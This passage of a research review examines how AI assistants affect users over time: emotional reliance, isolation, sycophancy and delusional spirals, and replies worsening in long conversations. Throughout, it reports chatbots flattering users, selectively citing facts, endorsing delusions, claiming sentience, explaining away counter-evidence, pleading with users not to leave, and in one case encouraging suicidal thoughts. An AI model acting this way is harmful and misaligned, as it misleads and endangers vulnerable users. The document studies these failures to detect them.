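A further 3,850 conversations showed moderate or severe reliance. The severe cases included people who consulted Claude before doing almost anything, with questions such as "should I shower or eat first". Some dismissed therapy or family as useless, and some avoided other help even though Claude had recommended it. In most of the 3,850 conversations, the user seemed to have partial support from other people. In about a quarter, that support was absent or had broken down, although a single conversation could not show whether this happened before or after the person began to rely on Claude.

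Conversations with stronger signs of reliance also tended to have higher ratings for the three risks. One model assigned both sets of ratings from the same text, so part of this correlation may come from a tendency to give higher ratings on both to conversations that appear troubling overall.

### What approval ratings mean for training

Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 in which users had rated Claude's replies with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations judged moderate or severe for any of the three risks received a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation.

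Approval was also above average where users had visibly adopted false beliefs, but well below average where they showed signs of having acted against their values or accepted someone else's value judgements. That makes sense, because these signs often included regret, whereas people who have been misled generally don't know it. Users can report only the harm they have noticed when they give a rating.

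This matters because developers have long used human approval in training. They collect people's choices between replies and train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which replies people will like. They then adjust the assistant so that its replies score well with the preference model. For example, a user might ask how to apologise to her brother and see two replies. In one, the assistant asks what she is sorry for, and in the other, it writes the message for her. If she prefers the second, training makes the assistant more likely to write finished messages for everyone. Her rating doesn't measure whether she could write the next apology herself, or whether her brother noticed that she hadn't written this one.

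To see whether this happens in practice, Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited the assistant to take over a user's judgement, and generated 32 replies to each. They then had the preference model choose the best reply from larger and larger samples. If the model favoured replies that took over, their share of its choices should have risen, but it hardly changed in either direction.

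The preference model did not seem to favor such replies the way users did, but it did not counteract that preference either. The ratings are also imperfect evidence, because people choose which conversations to rate, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply that left more to them. The share of rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk rose over the year, but the researchers could not tell whether the models, the users or the users' willingness to confide had changed.

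To train against growing reliance, a developer would need later feedback, such as users' answers a month afterwards about whether they were glad they had followed the advice. This feedback would still not identify the harm to people who remained misled.

### The four-week trial of 2025

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) was the first large experiment on these questions. It used GPT-4o, a model several generations old, so it is now mainly of historical interest. Researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

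People assigned the engaging voice talked with the chatbot for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 4.35 for those assigned text. After adjusting for time spent, the researchers found that both voice groups ended the trial slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than the text group. People assigned personal topics ended slightly lonelier but less dependent than those free to choose their topics.

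These comparisons only partly benefit from random assignment, because the type of chatbot changed how long people talked. Adjusting for that time compares groups that are no longer quite random. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Participants on average became a little less lonely and saw other people less over the four weeks, so holidays or the season could explain both changes.

The better-known result is that people who spent more time with the chatbot ended the trial lonelier and more dependent, and socialised less. Participants chose how much time to spend. The researchers adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, which rules out the simplest explanation, that lonely people chat more. But someone whose relationship ended in the second week would probably have chatted more and felt lonelier without either causing the other. Even the heaviest use was under 28 minutes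 a day, and the average was 5.32.

The researchers ran classifiers on ChatGPT's replies and found no sign that it was steering these people away from others. In text mode, an average of 23% of replies reminded the user of the value of human connection, but the text group still ended up more dependent than the voice groups.

### Later studies, with and without the assistant

Zhang and colleagues found a similar correlation among the Character.AI users they followed for a year. Those who used chatbots more at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with other people had lower well-being. The researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey, so they cannot tell whether chatbots replaced that time or made up for a lack of it.

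A more recent experiment deals with this problem by taking the assistant away. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, with about half in each group. A browser extension blocked the main services. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in the conversations collected.

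Loneliness fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. People in the two-week group also met others in person more often and felt better supported. The difference in loneliness persisted two weeks after the experiment ended. Giving up AI had no significant effect on mood or on broader well-being.

In their written comments, 7.7% of the two-week group described turning to people for something they would otherwise have sought from an AI, such as recipes from relatives or ideas from colleagues. A larger share, 42.3%, noticed little or no change in their social lives. The effect on the average user is therefore small, and many people may experience none.

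The recipes are more worrying for detection than the size of the effect suggests. If a user asks an assistant about lentils instead of calling their mother, the reply has replaced a phone call, even though the assistant did nothing to isolate the user. A reviewer could not tell this from the transcript, because it does not show that the user would otherwise have called. Replacing the call is also not clearly manipulation, since nothing has bypassed the user's judgement, and it is closer to what happened between the nurse and her friend.

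Zhao and colleagues found that loneliness fell more among people who had had ChatGPT accounts for longer, but they found no connection with daily minutes of use. This is hard to reconcile with the 2025 trial, where daily minutes were the main warning sign. One possible reason is that long-standing users have built the assistant into more of their routines.

The experiment has weaknesses too. Participants knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group. Everyone had agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the people who relied on it most.

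Other studies have found benefits. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites research in which an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or journaling, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. It also cites a six-week study in which students given a wellness companion felt better than those without one. But in a third study, daily texting with another person reduced loneliness more than texting with an AI companion, although the human pairs had first met briefly face to face.

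*Disrupted Companionship* (2026) describes research by Yuan and colleagues that combined interviews with social media posts. People who used AI companions valued the emotional support and the chance to rehearse social situations, but their posts showed increases in several kinds of distress. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained AI use, one by Kirk and colleagues and one by Luettgau and colleagues. Neither trial found a lasting benefit to well-being.

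Much of the disagreement depends on what the AI is compared with. An AI companion compares well with YouTube but less well with a person. The assistant could help the nurse at four in the morning, when she would otherwise lie awake, but leave her worse off on Sunday if she uses it instead of talking to her friend.

### Lawsuits and apps that discourage leaving

Court cases describe much more severe isolation than any of these studies measured. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, filed in a federal court in Florida in October 2024, a mother alleges that her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, became deeply attached to a Character.AI persona. According to Nguyen and colleagues' summary of the complaint, he withdrew from offline activities and experienced the chatbot as a romantic partner before he died by suicide.

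These are one side's allegations. The order of events in the complaint matches the loop between reliance and isolation, but a plaintiff arguing that the company is responsible has no reason to dwell on other causes. A single case also can't show how often such attachment leads to withdrawal, though it can help researchers decide which cases to look for. Nguyen and colleagues' study would have missed a case like this one, because its donors were adults and the boy was 14.

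An app can also discourage its users from leaving. Zhang and colleagues mention emotional appeals and attempts to prolong engagement among the behaviours earlier research has found in chatbots. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study by De Freitas and colleagues on emotional manipulation by AI companions. A companion that responds to "goodnight" with "please don't leave me alone" would be one of the easier cases for a per-message classifier, because the plea directly follows the goodbye.

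Less obvious pressure may also work. One user in Nguyen and colleagues' study had a companion that regularly expressed support and admiration. Although the companion had not pleaded, the user wrote back that they felt guilty for not making more time for it. A reviewer would have to decide whether ordinary warmth becomes pressure when it comes from a product that is available all day.

In their trial, Fang and colleagues checked how often the chatbot failed to notice that a user was uncomfortable or needed space. Their classifier flagged this in about 14% of replies in the engaging voice and 3% of replies in text. The researchers suspect that the voice sometimes interrupted people, which may explain part of the difference.

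### Reliance that people choose

People rely on doctors, spouses and reading glasses, and nobody considers this a problem. A man who has trouble writing after a stroke might have an AI assistant draft every letter he sends. He would score highly on reliance and on using scripts word for word, yet he might be more independent than he was without it. Sharma and colleagues give a similar example of a GPS user who can't navigate by the stars.

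Nguyen and colleagues add that any list of worrying behaviours contains assumptions about how people ought to seek support. Those assumptions most affect people with few other sources of support. The user who felt guilty about neglecting the companion also credited it with keeping them alive. A provider that interrupted that relationship over a few flagged messages could do real harm, so Nguyen and colleagues favour responses that become stronger only as the evidence does.

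The objection is right about much reliance, but people can choose each step without choosing the whole pattern. The nurse chose to talk to the assistant every night, but she did not choose for her friend to lose track of her life, and she may not have noticed it happening. The participants who gave up ChatGPT for two weeks may have been in a similar position, if they had not known that using it was the reason they were seeing fewer people.

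She might still think the exchange is worth it, and that is her decision, but she can only make it if she knows what she has given up. An assistant could help by asking, after the tenth night, whether her friend knows about any of this.

How often a user disagrees with the assistant may be a better sign of harmful reliance than how often they consult it. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged, users rarely challenged Claude's moral verdicts, and challenged its scripts and plans only somewhat more often. A nurse who asks for advice every night but ignores half of it is probably in less danger than one who asks once a week and always follows it.

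## Slow shifts of framing and belief

A user who keeps all their friends can still lose track of a question. Suppose a retired bus driver is researching his family with an AI assistant and finds a Victorian sea captain with his surname. He jokes that "Grandad the captain" would have hated buses, and the assistant plays along with what is, at this point, only a way of speaking.

In the second week, the assistant remarks that a love of long routes must run in the family. In the third, he finds a baptism record in which the captain's only son has the wrong name, and the assistant replies, correctly, that clerks often wrote down a middle name instead. By the sixth week he is asking how to tell his cousins that the captain's house should have come to them, and the assistant drafts the letter. Nobody has established that the captain was his ancestor, but the assistant assumes it in its later replies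 and explains away the one record that counts against it.

Moore and colleagues describe much stranger shifts in belief in the logs of the 19 people they studied. One participant began by using a chatbot to write fiction and ended up believing that it was a sentient version of a fictional character. Another, who was discussing whether the chatbot was sentient, showed it articles and accounts from people they knew that suggested it was not. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something others wanted to suppress, a belief that makes an expert's denial look like further proof.

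The purpose of the conversations can change just as gradually. *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine people who said they had been through such an episode. Many had started with practical or creative work and drifted into emotional support, role-play or intensive collaboration on large theories. Some came to treat the chatbot as an "intellectual authority". These accounts rely on memory, and people who have escaped a false belief may remember the way they came to it as more orderly than it was.

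Osler (2025) suggests in *Hallucinating with AI* that people find a chatbot's agreement so convincing because they use it like a notebook, to store and work out their thoughts, but it also answers like a companion. Hearing "your captain" from a conversational partner feels like confirmation to the bus driver in a way that rereading his own guess in a notebook would not. One of Osler's cases is Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a Replika companion in 2021 that he was a trained assassin and planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II. It assured him that he was well trained. Chail had clinically diagnosed delusions, so his case is better evidence that a chatbot can sustain a belief than that it can start one.

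### A model of a flattering chatbot

It would be easy to put all this down to gullibility or illness. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, therefore asked whether a perfectly rational user could end up in the same place. Their simulated user wants to know which of two claims is true and starts out 50% confident in each. Every round of conversation has four steps:

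1. The user voices one of the claims, with a probability equal to her current confidence in it.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts. Each fact supports the true claim with probability 3/5 and the false one with probability 2/5.
3. With probability *π*, the chatbot flatters her. It reports whatever would most raise her confidence in the claim she voiced, inventing it if necessary. Otherwise, it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
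4. The user updates her confidence by Bayes' rule.

If *p*ₜ(*H*) is her confidence in claim *H* at round *t*, and *r* is the reply, the update is

*p*ₜ₊₁(*H*) ∝ *P*(*r* | *H*) × *p*ₜ(*H*)

where *P*(*r* | *H*) is how likely she thinks that reply would be if *H* were true. This depends on how she thinks the chatbot chooses its replies. A naive user assumes that it never flatters (*π* = 0), so each reply multiplies her odds by (3/5) / (2/5) = 1.5 in favour of whichever claim it supports. Starting from even odds, she needs twelve more replies for a claim than against it to become 99% sure, since 1.5¹² is about 130.

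The chatbot in this model only supports what she has just said, with no aim of convincing her of anything. But as she grows more confident in a claim, she voices it more often, so the chatbot supports it more often.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds for each value of *π* and counted how many users became at least 99% sure of the false claim. With an impartial chatbot, almost none did. The rate was significantly higher at *π* = 0.1 and reached 50% at *π* = 1. When *π* = 1, the replies contain no information about the world, and the user becomes certain of whichever claim she voiced first.

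Made-up facts only partly explain how the flattering chatbot misled users. A chatbot that made up facts at random, regardless of what the user had said, also misled some users, but fewer. When the flattering chatbot could state only true facts, it misled fewer users than before, but still more than an impartial chatbot did, because it could choose which facts to mention.

### Twenty-five evenings of true records

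The bus driver's research can show how true facts mislead. Suppose the captain was not his ancestor, and the assistant looks at two records every evening. Each record has a 2/5 probability of fitting the captain story, compared with 3/5 if the captain had been his ancestor. The assistant mentions one record each evening and never invents anything. But the man always says he hopes he is descended from the captain, so the assistant mentions a record that fits whenever it has one.

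The probability that neither record fits is 3/5 × 3/5 = 0.36, so there is at least one fitting record to mention on 64% of evenings. Over 25 evenings, he would typically hear about 16 records that fit and 9 that don't. If he treats each as independent, randomly chosen evidence, he multiplies his odds by 1.5 sixteen times and divides them by 1.5 nine times, which leaves him 94% sure of something false.

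If he knows how the assistant chooses, the same 25 reports change his odds by different amounts. He would hear about a fitting record on 84% of evenings if the captain were his ancestor and on 64% if not, so each report of a fitting record multiplies his odds by only 0.84 / 0.64, or about 1.31. If he hears about a record that doesn't fit, he can infer that the other one didn't fit either, so that report multiplies his odds by 0.16 / 0.36, or about 0.44.

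| How the assistant chooses | What the man assumes | Final odds for the captain | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random (10 fit, 15 don't) | At random | 1.5¹⁰ / 1.5¹⁵ ≈ 0.13 | 12% |
| A fitting record if it has one (16 fit, 9 don't) | At random | 1.5¹⁶ / 1.5⁹ ≈ 17 | 94% |
| A fitting record if it has one (16 fit, 9 don't) | A fitting record if it has one | 1.31¹⁶ × 0.44⁹ ≈ 0.05 | 5% |

So knowing that the assistant flatters can make an enormous difference, but only if the user knows exactly how it flatters, and few people do. Chandra and colleagues simulated an "informed" user who knew that the chatbot might flatter but had to work out how often from its replies. She did much better than the naive user at every level of flattery. But when that level, *π*, was between 0.1 and 0.5, she still became sure of the false claim more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above 0.5, the chatbot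 flattered so often that she noticed and stopped trusting its replies.

A chatbot limited to true facts was harder for her to see through than one that invented facts. Chandra and colleagues suspect that choosing among true facts leaves fainter statistical traces than inventing them. They also note that two real users, Allan Brooks and Eugene Torres, kept spiralling even though both suspected their chatbots of sycophancy. Torres, an accountant, came to believe he was trapped in a false universe.

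Chandra and colleagues consider their ideal reasoner an upper bound on how well people could resist a flattering chatbot. That seems doubtful, because someone who ignores everything a chatbot says reasons badly but can't be flattered into false certainty. The simulated user also has no friends, books or second chatbot to consult. The model shows that flattery can produce false certainty even in someone who reasons perfectly from her beliefs about the chatbot, but it can't be used to estimate how often this happens to real people.

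### Selected examples in a five-minute experiment

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) derives a similar result and tests it on people. In its model, the chatbot draws its examples from a world in which the user's guess is true, but the user takes them for examples from the real world. Individual users then become more and more certain, while confidence in each hypothesis, averaged over many users, does not change. If users start out 70% confident in one theory and 30% in another, about 70% of users end up sure of the first and about 30% of users end up sure of the second. A provider that tracked only the average opinion of its users would see no change.

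In the experiment, 557 people tried to guess the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but most people guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess, rated their confidence, and received another example from a chatbot running GPT-5.1. The researchers randomly assigned people to chatbots that chose examples in different ways.

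| How the chatbot behaved | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Random examples that obeyed the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Examples that contradicted the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Examples that fitted the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on choosing examples | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People using the ordinary chatbot found the rule about as rarely as people using one that researchers had told to confirm their guesses. Another group used a chatbot that was told to praise them enthusiastically but given no instructions about examples, and 11.8% of them found the rule. This suggests that the choice of examples mattered more than the praise, which is a problem for detection because praise is much easier to spot.

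Batista and Griffiths cite similar findings by Rathje and colleagues, in which brief conversations with sycophantic AI left people more certain and more extreme in their attitudes, and by Cheng and colleagues, in which people in a conflict became more convinced that they were in the right. However, the number puzzle took the median participant only 5.4 minutes, and participants had little reason to care about the answer. More people in the random group than in the confirming group also left before giving a final confidence rating (16.1% against 1.8%), which may have distorted the comparison of confidence. The experiment supports the mechanism over three rounds, but it doesn't show whether the mechanism works the same way over months, on a belief that someone cares about.

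### The 19 sets of chat logs

Moore and colleagues gathered the largest body of such evidence from 19 volunteers, many of whom they reached through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who say chatbots harmed them. It contains 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The median conversation had 14 messages and the longest had 5,067. One participant wrote or received 31% of the messages, while five others each supplied a single conversation. All 19 participants showed delusional thinking because the researchers excluded logs without evidence of it.

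They read parts of the logs and drew up 28 labels ("codes") for sycophancy, delusional content, the relationship between user and chatbot, mental health, and harm to oneself or others. A Gemini 3 model then scored each message on the labels that applied to its sender, user or chatbot, with the three preceding messages as context. It found signs of delusion in more than 45% of all messages, including those in which the chatbot claimed to have feelings or talked about awakening. Users themselves endorsed a delusion in 15.5% of their messages.

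To check the labels, people rated 560 messages, half of them chosen because the model had flagged them. The model agreed with the majority of three raters at a Cohen's kappa of 0.566. The raters agreed with one another at 0.613 on a related measure, so the task is hard for people too. Most of the model's errors were false positives. It flagged 116 of the 369 messages that the raters thought did not deserve the label, and missed only 8 of the 191 that they thought did.

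The percentages are therefore probably too high for some labels. The table gives the average share of each participant's messages that received a label and how many of the model's flags the raters confirmed.

| Label | Sender | Average share of messages | Flags confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praises or encourages the user | Chatbot | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Talks of awakening, emergence or similar themes | Chatbot | 41.7% | 13 of 14 |
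| Attributes grand significance to the user or the ideas | Chatbot | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Restates what the user said | Chatbot | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Endorses a delusion | Chatbot | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Claims or implies sentience | Chatbot | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| Treats the chatbot as sentient | User | 20.6% | 7 of 12 |
| Endorses a delusion | User | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |
| Explains away counter-evidence | Chatbot | 2.7% | No flags to check |

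If only 4 in 13 flags for grand significance are correct, the true rate could be nearer 12% than 37.5%, although thirteen messages are too few for a firm correction. The flags for claims about sentience are correct much more often.

Moore and colleagues also found that conversations continued more than twice as long after messages expressing romantic interest, from either side, as after other messages. Conversations also continued more than 50% longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient. Romance may keep people talking, but this analysis can't establish that. It compared messages at the same relative position, such as halfway through, and a message halfway through a long conversation always has more messages after it than one halfway through a short conversation. The result therefore means that romantic messages are more common in long conversations, which would also be true if people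 only became romantic after talking for a long time.

After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely than usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim sentience. Part of this increase comes from comparing romantic conversations with all others, including those about physics.

### The 185 reports

Chat logs seldom show how long an episode lasted or whether the person knew that something was wrong. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports of harm submitted to the Human Line Project between August 2025 and February 2026. Affected users wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners, friends or others wrote the rest. Clinicians found descriptions consistent with delusional beliefs in 102 of the reports, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated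 the beliefs.

Only 64 reports gave the length of chatbot use. The median was 12 months, and half fell between 5 and 24 months. These figures cover all use of the chatbot, including any harmless use before the problems began. Symptoms lasted a median of four months in the 84 reports that gave their duration. Both medians suggest that a provider would often have had weeks or months to notice a problem, but neither shows that the belief grew steadily over that time.

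In 40.5% of the reports, the clinicians recorded a loss of insight, meaning the person could no longer see that their beliefs might be mistaken or a sign of illness. The figure was about 22% when the affected person wrote the report and 60% when someone else did. People who have lost insight are less likely to report it, or to report anything, which probably explains some of the gap. Relatives may also write mainly about the worst cases. Either way, a provider that relies on user complaints will hear least from users who are convinced their beliefs are true.

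These reports don't independently confirm the chat logs, because both collections drew on the same support group and some people may appear in both. Nobody verified the diagnoses.

### Whether the chatbot caused the belief

People had delusions about technology long before chatbots. As early as 1919, psychiatrists described patients who believed a machine was influencing them through invisible wires, and later delusions involved radio and television. Someone who is becoming psychotic may talk to a chatbot about his beliefs simply because it is there, and might have become just as ill without it. About a third of the 185 reports mentioned an earlier mental illness, although only 5.9% mentioned psychosis.

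Something else, such as a manic episode, could also cause both the long conversations and the beliefs. A person in a manic episode sleeps little, talks a great deal and has grandiose ideas. Their logs would contain thousands of messages about cosmic discoveries even if the chatbot had no effect on the person.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) examines the order of messages in the same 19 people's logs to find out who was influencing whom. Its statistical model uses earlier endorsements of delusions by the person and the chatbot to predict the log-odds that the next message will endorse one. In the model, each endorsement influences later messages from both its sender and the other party, and this influence fades. The model estimates the initial strength of each influence and its half-life, counted in messages by the party being influenced.

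| Influence | Initial strength | Half-life in messages | Average push (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

When Mehta and colleagues removed the chatbot's influence on the user from their model, it fitted the logs significantly worse. Users had a strong effect on the chatbot that faded almost at once, while the chatbot had a weaker but longer-lasting effect on users. The largest average effect was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones, and once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to continue. In the bus driver's case, this would mean the assistant kept bringing up the captain after he first joked about it.

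This makes it less likely that chatbots merely echo what users bring to them, but as Mehta and colleagues acknowledge, the order of messages does not prove cause. A conversation that turns to telepathy will produce more endorsements from both sides for as long as it stays on that topic, whoever is influencing whom. The labels record what people wrote rather than how firmly they believed it, so a chatbot that got an already convinced user to say more would appear to have deepened the conviction. The model that assigned the labels was also given the three preceding messages, and a delusional reply from the chatbot may have made it more likely to label the user's next message as delusional.

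Morrin and colleagues point to timing as another clue. In reports that gave a date, the harm mostly began between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic. But chatbot use was also growing, which could explain the timing too.

None of the studies of real cases has a comparison group of people who talked to the same chatbots for as long, about similar subjects, and came to no harm. If the chatbots flattered those people just as much, flattery alone could not explain why others were harmed. An experiment would give stronger evidence, but trying to induce delusions in volunteers would be unethical. Replay tests built from the logs avoid this problem by testing only the chatbot, so they can't show how its replies affect a person.

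The evidence so far supports the modest claim that flattery can mislead a rational user in theory, that selected examples briefly misled people in an experiment, and that chatbots repeated and sustained delusional ideas in severe cases. It remains plausible that many of the users in those severe cases would have become ill anyway, and that a chatbot that kept agreeing made some of them worse.

### Telling a shift of framing from a change of mind

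Suppose the bus driver had found a will in which the captain left his watch to the bus driver's great-grandmother and called her his daughter. He would have moved just as far, from a joke to a firm belief, but the change would have been justified. Measuring how far a belief moved is therefore not enough to distinguish the two cases. Nor is checking whether it moved steadily in one direction, since anyone who starts out wrong and learns from good evidence also moves steadily.

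A better detector would look at what changed his mind. A judge reading the whole conversation could find where the captain is first treated as a relative and where a reply first depends on that, then list everything that came up between those two points. The list contains a will in one version of the story, and a joke, a remark about long routes and an excuse for a clerk in the other. The judge can see this difference without knowing who the captain's descendants were.

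How the man responds to counter-evidence is also informative. Explaining away a record can be reasonable, because clerks did make mistakes. But an honest explanation can be checked, for instance by seeing whether the same clerk used middle names for other children, and it should leave him a little less sure than before. If every conflicting record leaves him just as certain or more so, no record could have changed his mind.

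A provider could also test the assistant by reversing the user's opinion. It would keep the same records, rewrite the man's messages so that he hopes the captain is no relation, and compare the assistant's replies. If the assistant now treats the wrong name on the baptism record as decisive, its earlier agreement gave him no evidence about his family. Batista and Griffiths give an everyday example in which a user asks a chatbot whether films are getting longer, or whether they are getting shorter, and it will probably agree either way. In the odds calculation, a reply that is equally likely whether or not the claim is true multiplies the odds by 1.

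*BASIL* (2025) applies a related idea to language models. It compares changes in a model's judgement with what Bayes' rule would permit, to separate those that reflect new evidence from those that merely please the user. Its measures do not require a known right answer. *BASIL* tests whether models give in to users, but a detector for cumulative manipulation would have to test the reverse, and a person's probabilities are much harder to find out than a model's.

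These tests would still misjudge some people. Someone may leave a religion, forgive a father or decide they never wanted to be a lawyer without learning any new facts. Good therapists shift framings on purpose, for example by helping a patient see exhaustion where he had seen laziness. Mehta and colleagues warn that religious, figurative and joking statements are especially easy to misclassify, and they consider their own labels unfit for diagnosis or automated enforcement. Users are also entitled to change their minds for poor reasons. It therefore makes more sense to judge the assistant's conduct than the user's conclusion. An assistant should not keep supplying poor reasons because the user likes them.

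Nobody has yet shown that a model can apply these tests reliably to real conversations. The closest label in the chat logs is the one for explaining away counter-evidence. Moore and colleagues checked it on 20 messages, and when one of the three raters thought they had found an example, the other two disagreed.

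## How assistants behave as a conversation gets longer

Suppose a woman with a heart condition tells an assistant that she is going to cancel an appointment with her cardiologist. If this is her first message, the assistant will probably ask why and suggest that she keep the appointment. But the same assistant might reply that she knows her own body best if this is her four-hundredth message, after weeks of talking about breathing exercises and doctors who don't listen.

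A long conversation doesn't alter the model. Each time a user writes, the application sends the model the whole conversation so far, and the model generates a reply to all of it. When a user sends the same message early in one conversation and late in another, the model receives different text before it. If a longer history makes a bad reply more likely, a provider that tests its assistant only on opening messages will think the assistant is safer than it is.

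### Why replies might get worse

A language model continues a text, and its own earlier replies are part of that text. If its last fifty replies sympathised with the piano teacher about her doctors, they act as examples of how this assistant talks, so the next one will probably sympathise too. This fits Mehta and colleagues' finding that the largest average influence in the delusional logs was the effect of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones.

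Training may also matter. Developers probably train assistants on few conversations as long as hers, so the training may have less effect on the four-hundredth reply than on the first. This explanation is hard to check because developers rarely publish the lengths of the conversations they use.

The developer's instructions come at the start, so they also make up a smaller share of the text as the conversation grows. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites research by Li and colleagues in which a model departed significantly from its instructions within eight rounds of conversation, possibly because the instructions carried less and less weight. However, according to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), the model was LLaMA-2-70B, which is now very old, and it was talking to itself.

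In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for such drift inside three newer open models. They recorded each model's internal activity while it played hundreds of characters, such as a bard or a ghost, and while it answered as an ordinary assistant. The difference between the average activity in the two cases gave them a scale for how close any reply is to the model's usual role. In simulated conversations of up to 15 exchanges, the models stayed close to that role when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. In one example, Llama 3.3 drifted during a conversation with a simulated user in distress and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

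Lu and colleagues found that the user's latest message predicted where the model's next reply fell on the scale better than the model's previous position did. That message alone predicted between 53% and 77% of the variation. If the piano teacher asked for help with a spreadsheet, the assistant would probably return to its usual role at once. A model may therefore drift largely because the user's messages drift, although those messages partly respond to the model's earlier replies.

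Drift may also stop growing. *Drift No More?* (2025) tested how far models strayed from what a user had originally asked for, and found that the drift levelled off and that reminders reduced it. A simple calculation shows how this can happen. If every exchange adds one unit of drift and a fifth of the existing drift fades, then

*d*ₜ₊₁ = 0.8 × *d*ₜ + 1

and the drift settles at 5 units, because 0.8 × 5 + 1 = 5. A reminder that halves the amount added would bring it down to 2.5.

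*ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models in long coding sessions and also found no uniform, gradual drift. Some models drifted substantially, and inserting one short exchange largely restored their usual manner. Coding sessions differ greatly from a conversation about a heart condition, but these results make it unsafe to assume that every extra message makes the next reply slightly worse.

### Replaying real conversations with more history

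To find out whether length matters apart from the user, a researcher can keep the user's messages fixed and change how much of the conversation the model sees before them. Moore, Mock and colleagues did this in *DelusionEval* (2026), published in August. They used 589 stretches of real conversation from 18 of the people who had reported psychological harm and donated their chat logs. The test replays each stretch to a new model:

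1. The researchers choose a stretch of up to 20 messages in which the original chatbot showed a particular behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion.
2. They give the new model the first user message and record its reply.
3. They then give it the original transcript up to the second user message, including what the original chatbot said, and record its reply to that.
4. They continue in this way to the end of the stretch, and an LLM judge scores each recorded reply for the behaviour.

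The new model's replies never enter the conversation, so every model responds to the same history. The judge looks for 16 behaviours, including two desirable ones (discouraging self-harm and discouraging violence).

To test the effect of length, Moore and colleagues added back the messages that had come immediately before a stretch of conversation. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of its replies without the extra history and in 41.1% with 350 extra messages.

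The extra messages contain many replies from the original chatbot, so the new model might simply be imitating them. To allow for this, the researchers fitted an equation for the probability that a reply shows a given behaviour:

*P*(behaviour) = *α* + *β*₁ × (*N* / 100) + *β*₂ × (*p* / 0.1)

Here *N* is the number of extra messages and *p* is the share of the chatbot's earlier replies that showed the behaviour. *β*₁ is the effect of 100 more messages when that share stays the same.

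| Category | Examples | Change in GPT-5.4 per 100 extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship | Expressing romantic interest, claiming a unique bond | About +6 percentage points |
| Delusional | Endorsing a delusion, claiming to be sentient | About +4 points |
| Discouraging harm | Discouraging self-harm or violence | About −4 points |
| Sycophancy | Praise, attributing grand significance to the user | No clear change |
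| Facilitating harm | Helping with self-harm or violence | No clear change |

The sycophancy result suggests that counting compliments can miss a deteriorating conversation. GPT-5.4 praised or encouraged the user in 61.7% of its replies without the extra history. With it, the model flattered users about as often but became less likely to discourage harm.

Imitation of the same behaviour doesn't seem to explain the whole effect of length, but the equation leaves out everything the user wrote. Another 350 messages from a conversation about a cosmic mission add content about the mission as well as length. A cleaner test would put 350 messages about something unrelated, such as recipes, before the same stretch of conversation. If the replies became just as bad, length itself would be the cause.

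Some evidence suggests that the subject of a conversation affects how assistants behave even when its length does not change. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) compared matched simulated conversations in which a user became increasingly distressed, with and without delusional beliefs. While the distress was mild, the odds that a model would intervene were 1.62 times as high if the user was also delusional. Once the distress was more serious, they were only about 0.63 times as high. The models detected the distress almost equally well in both cases, so they evidently noticed it.

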